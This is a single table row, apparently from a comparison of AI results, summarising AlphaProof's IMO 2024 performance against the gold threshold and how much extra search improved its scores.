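| IMO 2024, AlphaProof with a geometry system | Proof accepted by Lean | Gold threshold: 29 of 42 | 28, below the best people | Large: earlier versions could not catch up through search | Moderate: 10.5 points on past problems from 360 times as much search |
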